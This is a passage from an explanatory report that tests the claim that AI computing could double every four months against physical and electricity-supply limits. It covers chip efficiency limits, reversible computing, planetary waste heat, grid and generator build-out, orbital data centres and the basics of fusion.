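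Cooling the chips does not get around the limit. The minimum energy falls in proportion to temperature, but a refrigerator must then move the heat into room-temperature surroundings, and even a perfect refrigerator uses enough energy to bring the total back to the room-temperature minimum.

Amir (2026) reports in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* that an experimental superconducting memory bit at −269 °C can flip using an estimated five times the physical minimum energy. Its makers claim a millionfold energy advantage over today's chips, before counting refrigeration. A perfect refrigerator working between that temperature and 27 °C would multiply the energy use by about 72, reducing the advantage to about 14,000-fold, and real refrigerators would reduce it further. The device is also a single bit of memory, not a processor.

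### How far ordinary chips can improve

Almost all processors use CMOS, a technology in which transistors represent 0s and 1s as low and high voltages. The energy used per switch has fallen by a factor of about a million, from nanojoules in an old stand-alone transistor to femtojoules in a modern chip, according to Physics World.

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects typical figures for the energy used by current chips. The table compares them with the Landauer limit for one bit.

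| Operation | Energy | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 10^-16 to 10^-13 J | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 1.5 × 10^-13 J | 50 million |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 6 × 10^-13 J | 200 million |
| Reading one bit from main memory | 5 × 10^-12 J | 1.7 billion |

Reading a 16-bit number from memory takes about as much energy as 500 arithmetic operations. More efficient arithmetic circuits therefore save little energy in a chip that uses most of its power to move data.

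Chips can't fully close the gap to the limit, because heat makes electrons jump at random. The chance that a jump flips a bit falls roughly as e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy barrier that protects the bit. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. With a barrier of 40 kT, it could have hundreds of errors a second, while a barrier of 60 kT might reduce that to one in nine days. That barrier is almost 90 times the Landauer limit, and ordinary chips lose most of that energy as heat each time a transistor switches.

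Ho and colleagues estimated the lowest energy a CMOS chip could use for one operation by adding two terms:

energy = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

They estimated that a switch might take between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules, and that a 4-bit operation might need between 30 and 3,000 switches. The figure of 30 assumes a bare multiplier of about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at any one time. The figure of 3,000 allows for the control circuits of a real chip.

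Wires may matter even more than transistors. A wire's capacitance, which determines how much charge it takes to change its voltage, has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre for well over a decade, and Ho and colleagues thought it could improve tenfold at most. Lowering the voltage is more promising because the energy depends on the voltage squared. Going from today's 0.7 volts to their lower bound of 0.1 would cut the energy 49-fold, though leakage and errors are harder to control at such low voltages.

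They then repeatedly drew random values from all these ranges. The central result was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. The energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10^14 sixteen-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the efficiency of an H100.

The factor of 207 is a median. The range within one standard deviation, which is 0.7 orders of magnitude or a factor of five, is about 40 to 1,000. The ranges for the individual quantities are partly based on judgement, so the result is accurate only to about an order of magnitude. The estimate starts from the H100, a chip from 2022, and newer chips have already achieved some of the improvement.

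If efficiency kept rising 40% a year, it would take almost 16 years to improve 207-fold. It would have to improve that much in 31 months to hold power constant while computing demand doubled every four months. If models worked equally well with 4-bit numbers, using them for everything would extend the 31 months to just under four years.

After ten years of doubling every four months, computing would need 7.4 × 10^16 watts even with chips at the central limit. That is 21,000 times the world's present electricity output, not counting power for cooling. Chips five times more efficient than that would still need more than 4,000 times present output.

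Savings elsewhere in the data centre are small by comparison. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), less than half of the electricity goes to the chips. If engineers could eliminate all the rest, they would cut electricity use once by a factor of about 2.5, offsetting five months of eightfold annual growth.

Chips may also be getting harder to improve. In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) reports that data up to 2025 show Moore's law slowing for ordinary processors, although he still sees room for better software and smaller switches. In June 2026 IBM announced the first chip technology below one nanometre. In *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, Lee (2026) reports that it is up to 70% more energy efficient than IBM's 2-nanometre chip of 2021 and could reach the market within about five years. If computing demand grows eightfold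 a year, a 70% efficiency gain would offset about three months of growth.

### Reversible computing

Landauer's argument applies only when a computer erases information, so a computer that never erased anything would have no such minimum. This is the idea behind reversible computing, which IEEE's *Reversible Computing* defines as computing in which every step can run forwards or backwards without losing information.

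Ordinary logic gates lose information. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. When it outputs 0, the input could have been any of the other three pairs. If all four pairs are equally likely, the gate loses an average of about 1.2 bits per operation.

The Toffoli gate avoids this with three inputs and three outputs. It leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third only if both are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up with the same value an AND gate would give. Applying the gate again restores the original bits. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, notes that physics sets no minimum energy for such gates.

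But a long calculation built this way fills the memory with intermediate results, and clearing them in the usual way would again use the energy that erasure requires. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also of IBM, published a solution that Works in Progress compares to a hiker retracing their steps. The computer finishes the calculation, copies the answer and then runs the calculation backwards, which clears the intermediate results and leaves the copied answer.

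Running a calculation backwards at least doubles the number of steps, and keeping every intermediate result until the reversal takes a lot of memory. A computer can save memory by keeping only some results as checkpoints and recalculating the rest, but the extra work grows quickly. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026) explain in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* that each additional checkpoint doubles the length of the calculation a computer can complete without erasing anything, but nearly triples the number of steps. With room for eight checkpoints, a computer can complete at most 128 stages, which takes 2,187 steps under Bennett's schedule.

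Each of those steps uses some energy in a real machine. Thumann and Soloveichik proved that a very long calculation usually uses the least energy when the computer works reversibly for a block of stages, erases one checkpoint, and repeats. In one of their examples, an erasure uses eight times as much energy as a reversible step, and there is room for four checkpoints. The best block covers four stages with nine reversible steps and one erasure, which together use 17 units of energy. Erasing after every stage would use 36 units, roughly twice as much. If an erasure uses less energy than a reversible step, the computer should erase everything.

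#### Slower circuits that recover their energy

Reversible logic saves energy only in circuits that can recover the charge they use. An ordinary circuit connects a wire directly to the full supply voltage V, which wastes ½CV², where C is the capacitance. That loss is the same however slowly the circuit runs. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually over a time t and later draws the charge back into the power supply. With a resistance R, the loss is

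energy lost = (RC ÷ t) × CV²

Doubling the charging time of an adiabatic circuit halves the energy loss. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, explains why the circuit also needs reversible logic. When an adiabatic gate erases a bit, it has no path for returning the charge and loses the full switching energy, which is about a million times the Landauer limit. Reversible computing could therefore save energy long before chips approach that limit.

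In practice, slowing a circuit down stops saving energy at some point, because transistors leak current constantly and a circuit that runs too slowly loses more through leakage than it saves. Thornton's formula also includes a fixed loss, but it omits the losses in the power supply that generates the rising and falling voltages.

If each chip runs at a tenth of its normal speed, the same work also needs ten times as many chips. Quanta Magazine (2025) points out that AI suits this arrangement because many processors can share its calculations, and that cooler chips can sit closer together. But electricity accounts for about 7% of the yearly cost of an AI data centre, so cutting its use by nine-tenths would save about 6% of that cost, while the operator would have to buy ten times as many chips. Unless chips become much cheaper, slowing them down makes sense only where no one can get more power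 at any reasonable price.

It would also make the chip shortage worse. Doubling every four months for ten years already requires about 10 million times as many chips, all running at full speed. At a tenth of the speed, it would require 100 million times as many.

#### Where the technology stood in 2026

The most advanced reversible chip appears to be Ice River, from the London company Vaire Computing. In an August 2025 test, it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. It combines reversible logic with an energy-recovering power supply on the same chip, which Vaire's scientist Michael Frank says no one had done before. Ordinary chips achieve about the same saving in a year, and it would offset two months of demand growth at eightfold a year.

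Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Aatmesh Shrivastava, an engineer at Northeastern University, found the result exciting but expected the technology to take a long time to become mainstream. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* describes a company with a small team and seed funding whose early chips are meant to prove the concept. Vaire believes that all computation will be reversible in 15 years, which would be too late for a ten-year forecast even if it proved right.

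DeBenedictis counts about a dozen research programmes that have built adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to a commercial product. He blames the inductors, the coils that store energy between cycles, because they lose too much of it. He proposes using superconducting inductors instead, which he thinks could already serve the small chips that control quantum computers. But converting a large AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 would take hundreds of layers of the superconducting material.

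Design tools are another obstacle. Thornton found that engineers still lay out most adiabatic circuits by hand. In August 2026 he released software that converts ordinary circuit designs automatically. Its optional optimisation steps reduced the energy use of 15 of 19 test circuits, and the typical circuit used 9% less energy than the software's standard output. Thornton thinks adiabatic circuits are unlikely to benefit general-purpose processors but could be useful for the repetitive arithmetic in AI chips, with ordinary logic controlling them.

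*Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* (Loss, 2026) proposes a more radical design, which stores bits in electron spins and rotates the spins instead of moving charge. Loss calculates that a gate based on an already demonstrated device would use about 100 times the Landauer limit at 4 kelvin, and that a better one could go below the limit. Refrigeration would multiply the first figure by at least 75. No one has built a processor this way.

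### The heat

Electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The Stefan–Boltzmann law relates the power a body radiates to its temperature:

power = σ × area × T⁴

Here σ is 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power, and Earth's area is 5.1 × 10^14 square metres. Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it and absorbs the rest, about 1.2 × 10^17 watts. The law gives 255 kelvin, or −18 °C, as the temperature at which the planet as a whole radiates the same amount. The surface is warmer, averaging about 15 °C, because greenhouse gases trap heat near the ground.

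All the energy that people use today, around 20 terawatts, adds less than 0.02% to the absorbed sunlight, which is why waste heat plays almost no part in present global warming. With extra heat from AI, the new temperature is

T = 255 K × (1 + AI's power ÷ absorbed sunlight)^(1/4)

The next table follows the more favourable version of the four-month claim, in which chips become 40% more efficient every year.

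| End of year | AI's power | Share of absorbed sunlight | Rise in Earth's radiating temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 1.0 × 10^15 W | 0.9% | 0.5 °C |
| 2032 | 6.0 × 10^15 W | 5% | 3 °C |
| 2033 | 3.4 × 10^16 W | 28% | 16 °C |
| 2034 | 1.9 × 10^17 W | 160% | 69 °C |
| 2035 | 1.1 × 10^18 W | 920% | 200 °C |

By the end of 2035, Earth's radiating temperature would be about 182 °C, and the surface would presumably be hotter still. If chips didn't improve, the radiating temperature would be about 755 °C, hot enough to melt aluminium. If chips did improve but AI started from 6.5 gigawatts instead of 30, it would still be above 60 °C.

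Earth would settle at these temperatures if AI's power stopped growing at that level. The oceans would delay the warming only briefly, because at the 2035 level AI would release enough heat to warm all their water by 1 °C about every two months. The formula leaves out melting ice and extra water vapour, which would probably add to the warming at first.

The amount of heat added to Earth depends partly on how the electricity is generated. Coal, gas, nuclear and fusion plants release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, and most lose much of it as heat before it becomes electricity, so their total heat would exceed the figures in the table. Solar panels and wind turbines add little heat because they mostly redirect energy that Earth has already absorbed, but they can't supply more energy than arrives as sunlight. On this path, AI would need more than that by the end of 2034.

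Data centres in space would keep their heat away from Earth. However, at Earth's distance from the Sun, even perfect solar collectors would need an area 1.6 times Earth's surface to supply AI's power in 2035, and almost six times that area a year later.

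## Check how fast electricity supply can be built

If AI's computing doubled every four months, there would be too few power stations in the first or second year, well before sunlight became a limit in the ninth.

If computing demand kept doubling every four months, AI's power needs would grow 5.7-fold a year from about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, even with chips improving 40% annually. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the world's electricity use to rise by about 1,100 terawatt-hours a year until 2030, about 50% more than the average yearly rise of the past decade, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Meeting that rise would take 126 gigawatts of extra supply each year, running around the clock, for all uses, including factories, cars and air conditioners.

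| End of year | Power AI would need | Added during the year | Compared with the expected yearly growth in world electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 170 GW | 140 GW | 1.1 times |
| 2027 | 980 GW | 810 GW | 6 times |
| 2028 | 5,600 GW | 4,600 GW | 37 times |

Even if chips averaged 70% of full power, AI would need about four-fifths of the world's new electricity in the first year and 4.5 times all of it in the second. Starting from the Uptime Institute's estimate of 6.5 gigawatts, AI would need another 31 gigawatts in the first year and 175 in the second.

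The first of these years is almost over, and growth has been far slower. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) predicted that American data centres of all kinds would add 21 gigawatts in 2026. This is one of the highest forecasts, and it comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the AI industry.

### What data centres use, and what the IEA expects

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 1.7% of the world total and 17% more than in 2024, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Consumption by AI-focused data centres rose 50%. The IEA expects all data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of world demand, and consumption by the AI-focused ones to triple.

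The IEA's forecast of data centre electricity use in 2030 has hardly changed in a year. In 2025 the IEA estimated that data centres had used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and projected about 945 for 2030 (PV Tech, *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*). Investment has boomed since then, but *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) explains that bottlenecks in the supply of energy equipment and chips kept the forecast lower than it would otherwise have been. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects slightly more, roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

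That last figure comes from the Stated Policies Scenario, one of the *Outlook*'s three main scenarios. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, describes how they differ. The Current Policies Scenario includes only policies that governments have already put into law or into force. The Stated Policies Scenario adds those that governments have firmly developed but not yet brought in. The third starts from the goal of limiting global warming to 1.5 °C by 2100 and works backwards to the changes that would achieve it. The scenarios vary in energy and climate policy, so they aren't low, middle and high forecasts for AI.

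The IEA has also run sensitivity cases that vary how quickly people adopt AI, how fast efficiency improves and whether bottlenecks persist. Its 2025 forecast relied heavily on expected shipments of AI servers, which means it estimates how much electricity data centres will be able to use with the equipment they can get. The most defensible version of the four-month claim is about what users would buy if they could, so it's no surprise that the IEA's growth rates are lower.

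An increase from 485 to 950 terawatt-hours in five years is growth of 14% a year, or a doubling every five years. A tripling at AI-focused sites over the same period is growth of 25% a year. If efficiency also improves 40% a year, computing at those sites would grow about 1.7-fold a year and double every 15 months, which is still far slower than every four months.

This projection is probably too low for the next few years, because the computing power of chips sold has been growing 2.5-fold a year. It also assumes that growth at the AI-focused sites will halve from its 2025 rate of 50%. The IEA thinks bottlenecks make faster growth less likely before 2030, but possible afterwards, once investment in factories and grids has eased them.

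AI use can grow very fast even if electricity supply grows slowly. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. At that rate, with 50% more electricity after a year, data centres could do 15 times as many tasks of the same kind, which is faster than doubling every four months. But people have moved to heavier tasks, such as generating videos or running agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

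Other forecasters expect more growth than the IEA does. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) prepared with Epoch AI, covers the power needed to train the largest models. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) reports that the two organisations also projected that AI worldwide would need 100 gigawatts in 2030 if growth continued at its 2025 rate. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) cites a projection that American AI data centres will grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 in 2030. Horton points out that another tenfold increase by 2035 would take more electricity than all American customers now buy.

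Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the capacity that American data centres add each year to rise from 21 gigawatts in 2026 to 84 in 2030. If it rises by the same percentage each year, the five years' additions total about 236 gigawatts. Even at half power, this new capacity alone would use more electricity than the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use.

### From application to electricity

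Connecting a gigawatt-scale data centre to a reliable supply of electricity often takes longer than the two years needed to build it.

The developer first finds a site. Kauf counts 21 large AI data centres that companies are building in the United States, and all but two lie no more than 65 kilometres from a city with 100,000 or more inhabitants. Many projects are therefore close to where people live, and the IEA notes growing local opposition over electricity prices and the environment.

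Next, the developer asks the local utility for a connection. Engineers model how the grid would behave with the extra load, including on the hottest days and when a line or power station fails, and list the upgrades the grid would need. In Texas, developers were requesting tens of gigawatts a month in late 2025, while barely more than one gigawatt had won approval in the previous year, according to a SemiAnalysis article quoted by OODA Loop. Some of those requests were for data centres that would never be built, since developers often apply in several places for the same project.

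New power stations go through a similar queue. The median wait to connect a power plant to the grid has risen from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months, according to Works in Progress. Developers sometimes abandon projects even after signing full connection agreements. They have abandoned about 24 gigawatts of such projects since 2020 in the territory of PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues blame refused permits, late equipment and failed financing.

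The connection needs transformers, which change the voltage between the long-distance lines, the power stations and the site. Large ones now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months, according to the same analysts. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from the New York University research institute NYU DRI, estimates four to five years. Utilities also have to order high-voltage circuit breakers, which are scarce too, so they often deliver power later than promised. A utility might offer a developer 500 megawatts in 2027 and later postpone it to 2029, usually without paying a penalty.

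Finally, a gas power plant takes at least four years to build, and the most efficient type, which uses its exhaust heat to drive a second turbine, can take six. Worldwide orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and buyers now wait three to four years for one. Plants due to open in 2027 should already be at an advanced stage of construction, but satellite images show few that are.

| Power source | Typical time to build in the United States | Recent or expected additions in the United States |
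|---|---|---|
| Gas | 4 to 6 years | less than 10 GW a year in 2026 and 2027 |
| Solar | 1 to 2 years once it has a connection | more than 20 GW a year |
| Batteries | 1 to 2 years once they have a connection | more than 20 GW a year |
| Nuclear | more than 10 years for the last two large reactors | no new large reactor since 2024 |

The solar and battery figures are maximum outputs, which grid operators can't rely on when supplies are tight. Operators therefore estimate how much extra demand each new plant would let them serve reliably, a measure called effective load carrying capability. Solar panels in one region all produce at about the same time, so once there are enough to cover the afternoon, the risk of a shortage moves to the evening and another panel adds almost nothing to the demand the grid can reliably serve. Batteries that can discharge for four hours can cover the evening,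 but when the grid has plenty of them, the remaining risk comes from longer shortages.

After these adjustments, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the United States adds only about 15 gigawatts of dependable capacity a year, rising to more than 20 by 2030. Data centres have to share it with every other new customer. The researchers calculate spare capacity by subtracting peak demand and a safety reserve from dependable supply, and by their estimate it turns negative nationwide in 2027.

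PJM's own figures support them. In its auction for 2027–28, it secured enough supply for a 14.4% reserve, about 6.5 gigawatts short of its 20% target. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards, expects 13 of the continent's 23 grid areas to face shortfalls within ten years.

Nuclear power suits data centres because it runs day and night. Technology companies have signed contracts with existing nuclear plants and made agreements, some of them conditional, to buy from small modular reactors, which are meant to be quicker to build. Amazon has a 20-year agreement for 1,200 megawatts beside the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, but won't receive the full amount until 2032. A contract with an existing plant changes who gets the electricity but doesn't add any. The last two large American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, each took more than ten years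 from the first concrete to commercial operation. All the world's reactors have a capacity of about 400 gigawatts, roughly half of what doubling every four months would add to power demand in 2027 alone.

### The United States and China

China connected 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to the Delaware Valley Journal. Wind and solar made up 83% of that, and coal and gas accounted for 54 gigawatts.

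Consumption gives a fairer comparison, because wind and solar plants produce well below their maximum on average. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts that electricity use in 2026 will grow 5.5% in China and close to 2% in the United States. China generates about a third of the world's electricity, so its increase equals about 60 gigawatts running all year, compared with about 10 gigawatts for the United States. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* projects that American growth will stay close to 2% a year until 2030, more than twice the average rate of the past decade.

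The technology analyst Rui Ma toured China's AI centres in 2025 and found that people there considered energy a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025). Yet the largest known AI data centre is in Tennessee. American export controls have limited Chinese companies' access to the best chips, and plentiful electricity can't make up for that. Even China couldn't support a four-month doubling, which in its first year would have needed more than twice the country's entire increase in electricity use.

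### Is power the main constraint?

Many analysts think electricity is holding AI back in the United States. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity is the tightest limit on American computing. According to *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026), Goldman Sachs warned in October 2026 that the grid was becoming AI's biggest bottleneck. But Epoch AI argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025) that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

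Both sides accept that the grid is slow to add supply, but they disagree about whether companies can get around the delay by paying more, by using their own gas generators, solar panels and batteries, or by agreeing to cut their use when the grid is short of power.

AI companies can afford to pay extra to get power sooner. A gigawatt of AI computing can earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year, according to the SemiAnalysis article that OODA Loop quotes, while its electricity costs about $590 million a year on Epoch AI's figures. A year's revenue would therefore pay for 17 to 20 years of electricity. Opening a 400-megawatt site six months early would bring in about $2 billion more in revenue. A delay costs a company less than the revenue it loses, because revenue is not all profit and the company can put off buying some of the chips. But it would still be worth paying two or three times the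 normal price for power that arrives a year sooner.

#### On-site gas

Kauf reports that developers in the United States have proposed or begun 47 gigawatts of gas generation at data centres. Using satellite tracking, the IEA found that land clearing or construction had started at only about a fifth of the projects. It expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

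Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect far more on-site power. They think it will supply well over half of new American data centres from 2028, and that the market for the equipment will pass 50 gigawatts a year by 2029.

Much of the disagreement is about which machines people will use and how reliable those machines need to be. The IEA doubts that on-site gas is always quicker, because turbines are in short supply. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues answer that data centres can use fuel cells and piston engines, which new suppliers have delivered faster than many people feared.

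The IEA also calculates that a site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, because machines break down and AI's power use swings sharply. At that rate, 47 gigawatts of generators would reliably supply only 28 to 36 gigawatts of demand. But some AI companies now accept less reliable power. Data centres have traditionally aimed for 99.999% availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Many of Meta's own AI sites aim for 99%, which allows up to 88 hours, and have no backup generators. If other companies accept this too, on-site power becomes much cheaper and the IEA's forecast is probably too low.

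Even the higher forecast covers only tens of gigawatts a year. Doubling every four months would have required 140 gigawatts in 2026 and 810 in 2027. Factories would have to expand before they could make enough gas generators of any kind to supply that much power.

#### Solar power and batteries

Jigar Shah, a former US energy official, told Cipher that only solar panels and batteries can supply the extra electricity the American economy needs (*Here are four fast solutions in the current 'race' for power*). Factories can mass-produce both, and builders can install them quickly. Neil Chatterjee, a former energy regulator under President Trump, agreed but thought the country would also need some gas.

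Solar power looks less convenient for a data centre that runs all night. In a sunny place, panels produce about a quarter of their maximum output on average. Supplying one gigawatt around the clock would take at least four gigawatts of panels, plus batteries able to supply a gigawatt for about 16 hours. Cloudy weeks and battery losses would add to both. The United States adds 20 gigawatts or more of solar each year, which would supply about five gigawatts of data centres if all of it went to AI. Solar power makes more sense combined with gas generators, which could cover the nights and cloudy days and burn less fuel when the sun shines.

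#### Flexible use

Utilities build enough power stations for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so some capacity is idle the rest of the year. A data centre that could reduce its demand in those hours could use the idle capacity without a new plant. Researchers at Duke University estimated that American grids could take 76 gigawatts of new demand if that demand fell by the equivalent of a complete shutdown for 0.25% of the year, or about 22 hours. Each reduction would last less than two hours on average. With slightly more flexibility, the grids could take roughly 100 gigawatts, the figure that CFR, a foreign policy think tank, cites from the same study.

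Data centres can do this by pausing training, slowing down their answers or switching to batteries. The IEA thinks they could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030 anyway, to smooth out swings in their demand. They can also send requests to regions with spare power. According to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*, the US energy secretary's advisory board found that this would have little effect on users when a slight delay doesn't matter, but the board still saw a need for new gas, solar, wind and batteries.

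Texas has begun to write rules that let large sites connect if they accept limits on the power they take from the grid. A site with its own generators could run 1,000 megawatts of equipment where the existing lines could not supply that much, if it agreed never to take more than 100 megawatts from the grid. Under another arrangement, a site without generators could connect at full size, but the grid operator could order it to cut back when lines were overloaded.

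The Duke estimate covers national capacity and probably overstates how much of it developers can reach, because a particular site may still need new lines and transformers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect commercial and regulatory obstacles to slow the use of flexible demand. The country can also make this gain only once. If computing doubled every four months, AI would use up 100 gigawatts in about ten months.

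#### What the delays show

NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of American data centres planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellation by the middle of the year, and blames a shortage of electrical equipment. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think such reports are often exaggerated, and their count of new capacity for 2026 is almost twice as large. OpenAI's Stargate project is projected to reach more than 9 gigawatts by 2029, but by April 2026 Epoch AI found 0.3 gigawatts running in Abilene, Texas, and construction under way at six other American sites.

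Shortages of memory and advanced packaging can also delay data centres. Kauf lists both as bottlenecks alongside turbines, transformers and grid connections, and the IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Meanwhile, Epoch AI estimates that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3-fold growth a year. Combined with a 40% annual improvement in efficiency, that gives 3.2-fold annual growth in computing, almost exactly the rate Epoch AI measured for the largest site by counting chips.

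Epoch AI is probably right about the next two years. If computing grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency 1.4-fold, AI's power needs grow about 1.8-fold a year. From a base of 30 gigawatts, AI would need another 24 gigawatts worldwide in 2026 and another 42 in 2027. Companies that can pay for gas generators and flexible connections can plausibly get that much power, though some of their sites will open late.

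The same growth would be much harder to supply by the end of the decade. AI would need another 134 gigawatts in 2029 and another 240 in 2030. Even if the chips ran at only 70% of full power, the 2030 increase would exceed the growth the IEA expects in the whole world's electricity use. Unless power companies build much faster than they plan to, a shortage of electricity will then limit AI wherever a shortage of money or chips has not already done so.

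### Training across many sites, and computing in orbit

A company that can't get enough power in one place can divide a training run between several. Each site processes part of the data, and the sites regularly exchange the resulting changes to the model's weights. For a model with a trillion weights, stored as two bytes each, one full exchange sends about 2 terabytes. Sending that in ten seconds takes 1.6 terabits a second, which a modern long-distance optical fibre can carry.

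Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) describes a 10-gigawatt training run split across a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would need only about 0.8 gigawatts, which is much easier to find on an existing grid. But Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they spread training out. Dividing a run helps a company use spare power wherever it exists, but it doesn't reduce the total electricity needed. Inference needs less coordination than training because separate sites can answer separate requests.

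Putting data centres in orbit would avoid the grid altogether. Hilotin reported in *AI’s biggest bottleneck is no longer chips — it is electricity* in June 2026 that the power shortage was increasing interest in the idea. Supporters hope that SpaceX's Starship rocket will make orbital data centres practical for especially power-hungry computing, while most data centres stay on the ground.

In some orbits sunlight is almost continuous, so a satellite would need few batteries. Panels that convert 30% of the sunlight into electricity would have to cover about 2.4 square kilometres to supply one gigawatt. The chips would turn that electricity into heat, which the satellite would have to radiate because there is no air or water to carry it away. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, that would take about 0.8 square kilometres of two-sided radiators at 60 °C.

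Getting all this into space is the main difficulty. A rack of current AI servers weighs around 10 kilograms per kilowatt. If the panels, radiators and structure only doubled that, a one-gigawatt data centre would weigh 20,000 tonnes, almost 50 times as much as the International Space Station. Launching it would take 200 flights carrying 100 tonnes each. The 140 gigawatts that the four-month claim required in 2026 would have taken 28,000 flights, or 77 a day. Lighter designs could cut the number of flights to a fraction of this, but orbit won't supply a significant share of AI's power in the next few years.

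### The fastest growth that new power would allow

Computing can grow no faster than the growth in power supply multiplied by the growth in efficiency. The table shows this limit for several possible AI power supplies at the end of 2030, starting from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and assuming that efficiency keeps improving 40% a year.

| Assumption | AI's power at the end of 2030 | Growth in power per year | Growth in computing per year | Doubling time |
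|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's power triples, as the IEA expects for AI-focused data centres | 90 GW | 1.25× | 1.7× | 15 months |
| AI's power grows tenfold worldwide, as in the American projection that Horton cites | 300 GW | 1.6× | 2.2× | 10 months |
| AI takes all the new electricity that the IEA expects worldwide | 660 GW | 1.9× | 2.6× | 9 months |
| Computing doubles every four months | 183,000 GW | 5.7× | 8× | 4 months |

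The second row is about the most that power companies and on-site generators could plausibly deliver. It's close to what AI would get if the SemiAnalysis forecast were right and AI used every new American data centre. The third row would leave no power for growth in any other industry, or for the electric cars and air conditioners that account for much of the expected demand. Even then, computing would take nine months to double. To double it every four months on that much power, engineers would have to make chips 4.3 times as efficient every year.

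The growth rate would also fall over time, because adding 126 gigawatts a year is a large increase for an industry that starts at 30 gigawatts but a small one once it reaches 660. If AI took all the world's new electricity for ten years at that pace, its power would grow 43-fold and its computing about 1,200-fold, compared with the billionfold increase in the claim. Doubling the yearly additions after 2030 would raise the growth in computing only to about 1,800-fold. A new source of electricity would make much difference only if it were ready within a few years and builders added hundreds of gigawatts of it annually.

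## Judge whether fusion can supply the power in time

Fusion developers promise their first power plants between 2028 and the early 2030s, with outputs of 50 to 400 megawatts. No one has yet built a fusion machine that generates more electricity than it uses. Fusion can help AI keep growing only if the first plants work soon and companies then build hundreds more quickly.

### How fusion releases energy

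Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. Most developers plan to fuse two forms of hydrogen, deuterium (one proton and one neutron) and tritium (one proton and two neutrons). Each pair of nuclei that fuses forms a helium nucleus and a free neutron and releases 17.6 million electronvolts (MeV), or 2.8 × 10^-12 joules.

The neutron carries 14.1 MeV of that energy. Because it has no electric charge, it flies straight out of the fuel. A power plant would catch it in a thick layer around the fuel, called the blanket, and use the heat to make steam for a turbine. The helium nucleus keeps the other 3.5 MeV, stays in the fuel and helps keep it hot.

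Nuclei repel one another, so they fuse in useful numbers only above about 100 million °C. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons. The plasma must also be dense enough, and hold its heat long enough, for energy from the helium that fusion produces to replace the heat that escapes.

Suppose each cubic metre of plasma holds n fuel nuclei, half of them deuterium and half tritium. The helium heats it at a rate of (n/2)² × r × E, where r is a reaction rate that depends on the temperature and E is 3.5 MeV. The plasma contains thermal energy of 3nkT per cubic metre and loses it over a time τ, the confinement time. It can therefore keep itself hot if

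n × τ ≥ 12kT ÷ (r × E)

At about 170 million °C, the right-hand side is 2 × 10^20 seconds per cubic metre. Engineers can reach that figure with thin fuel that keeps its heat for seconds, or with extremely dense fuel that stays together for an instant.

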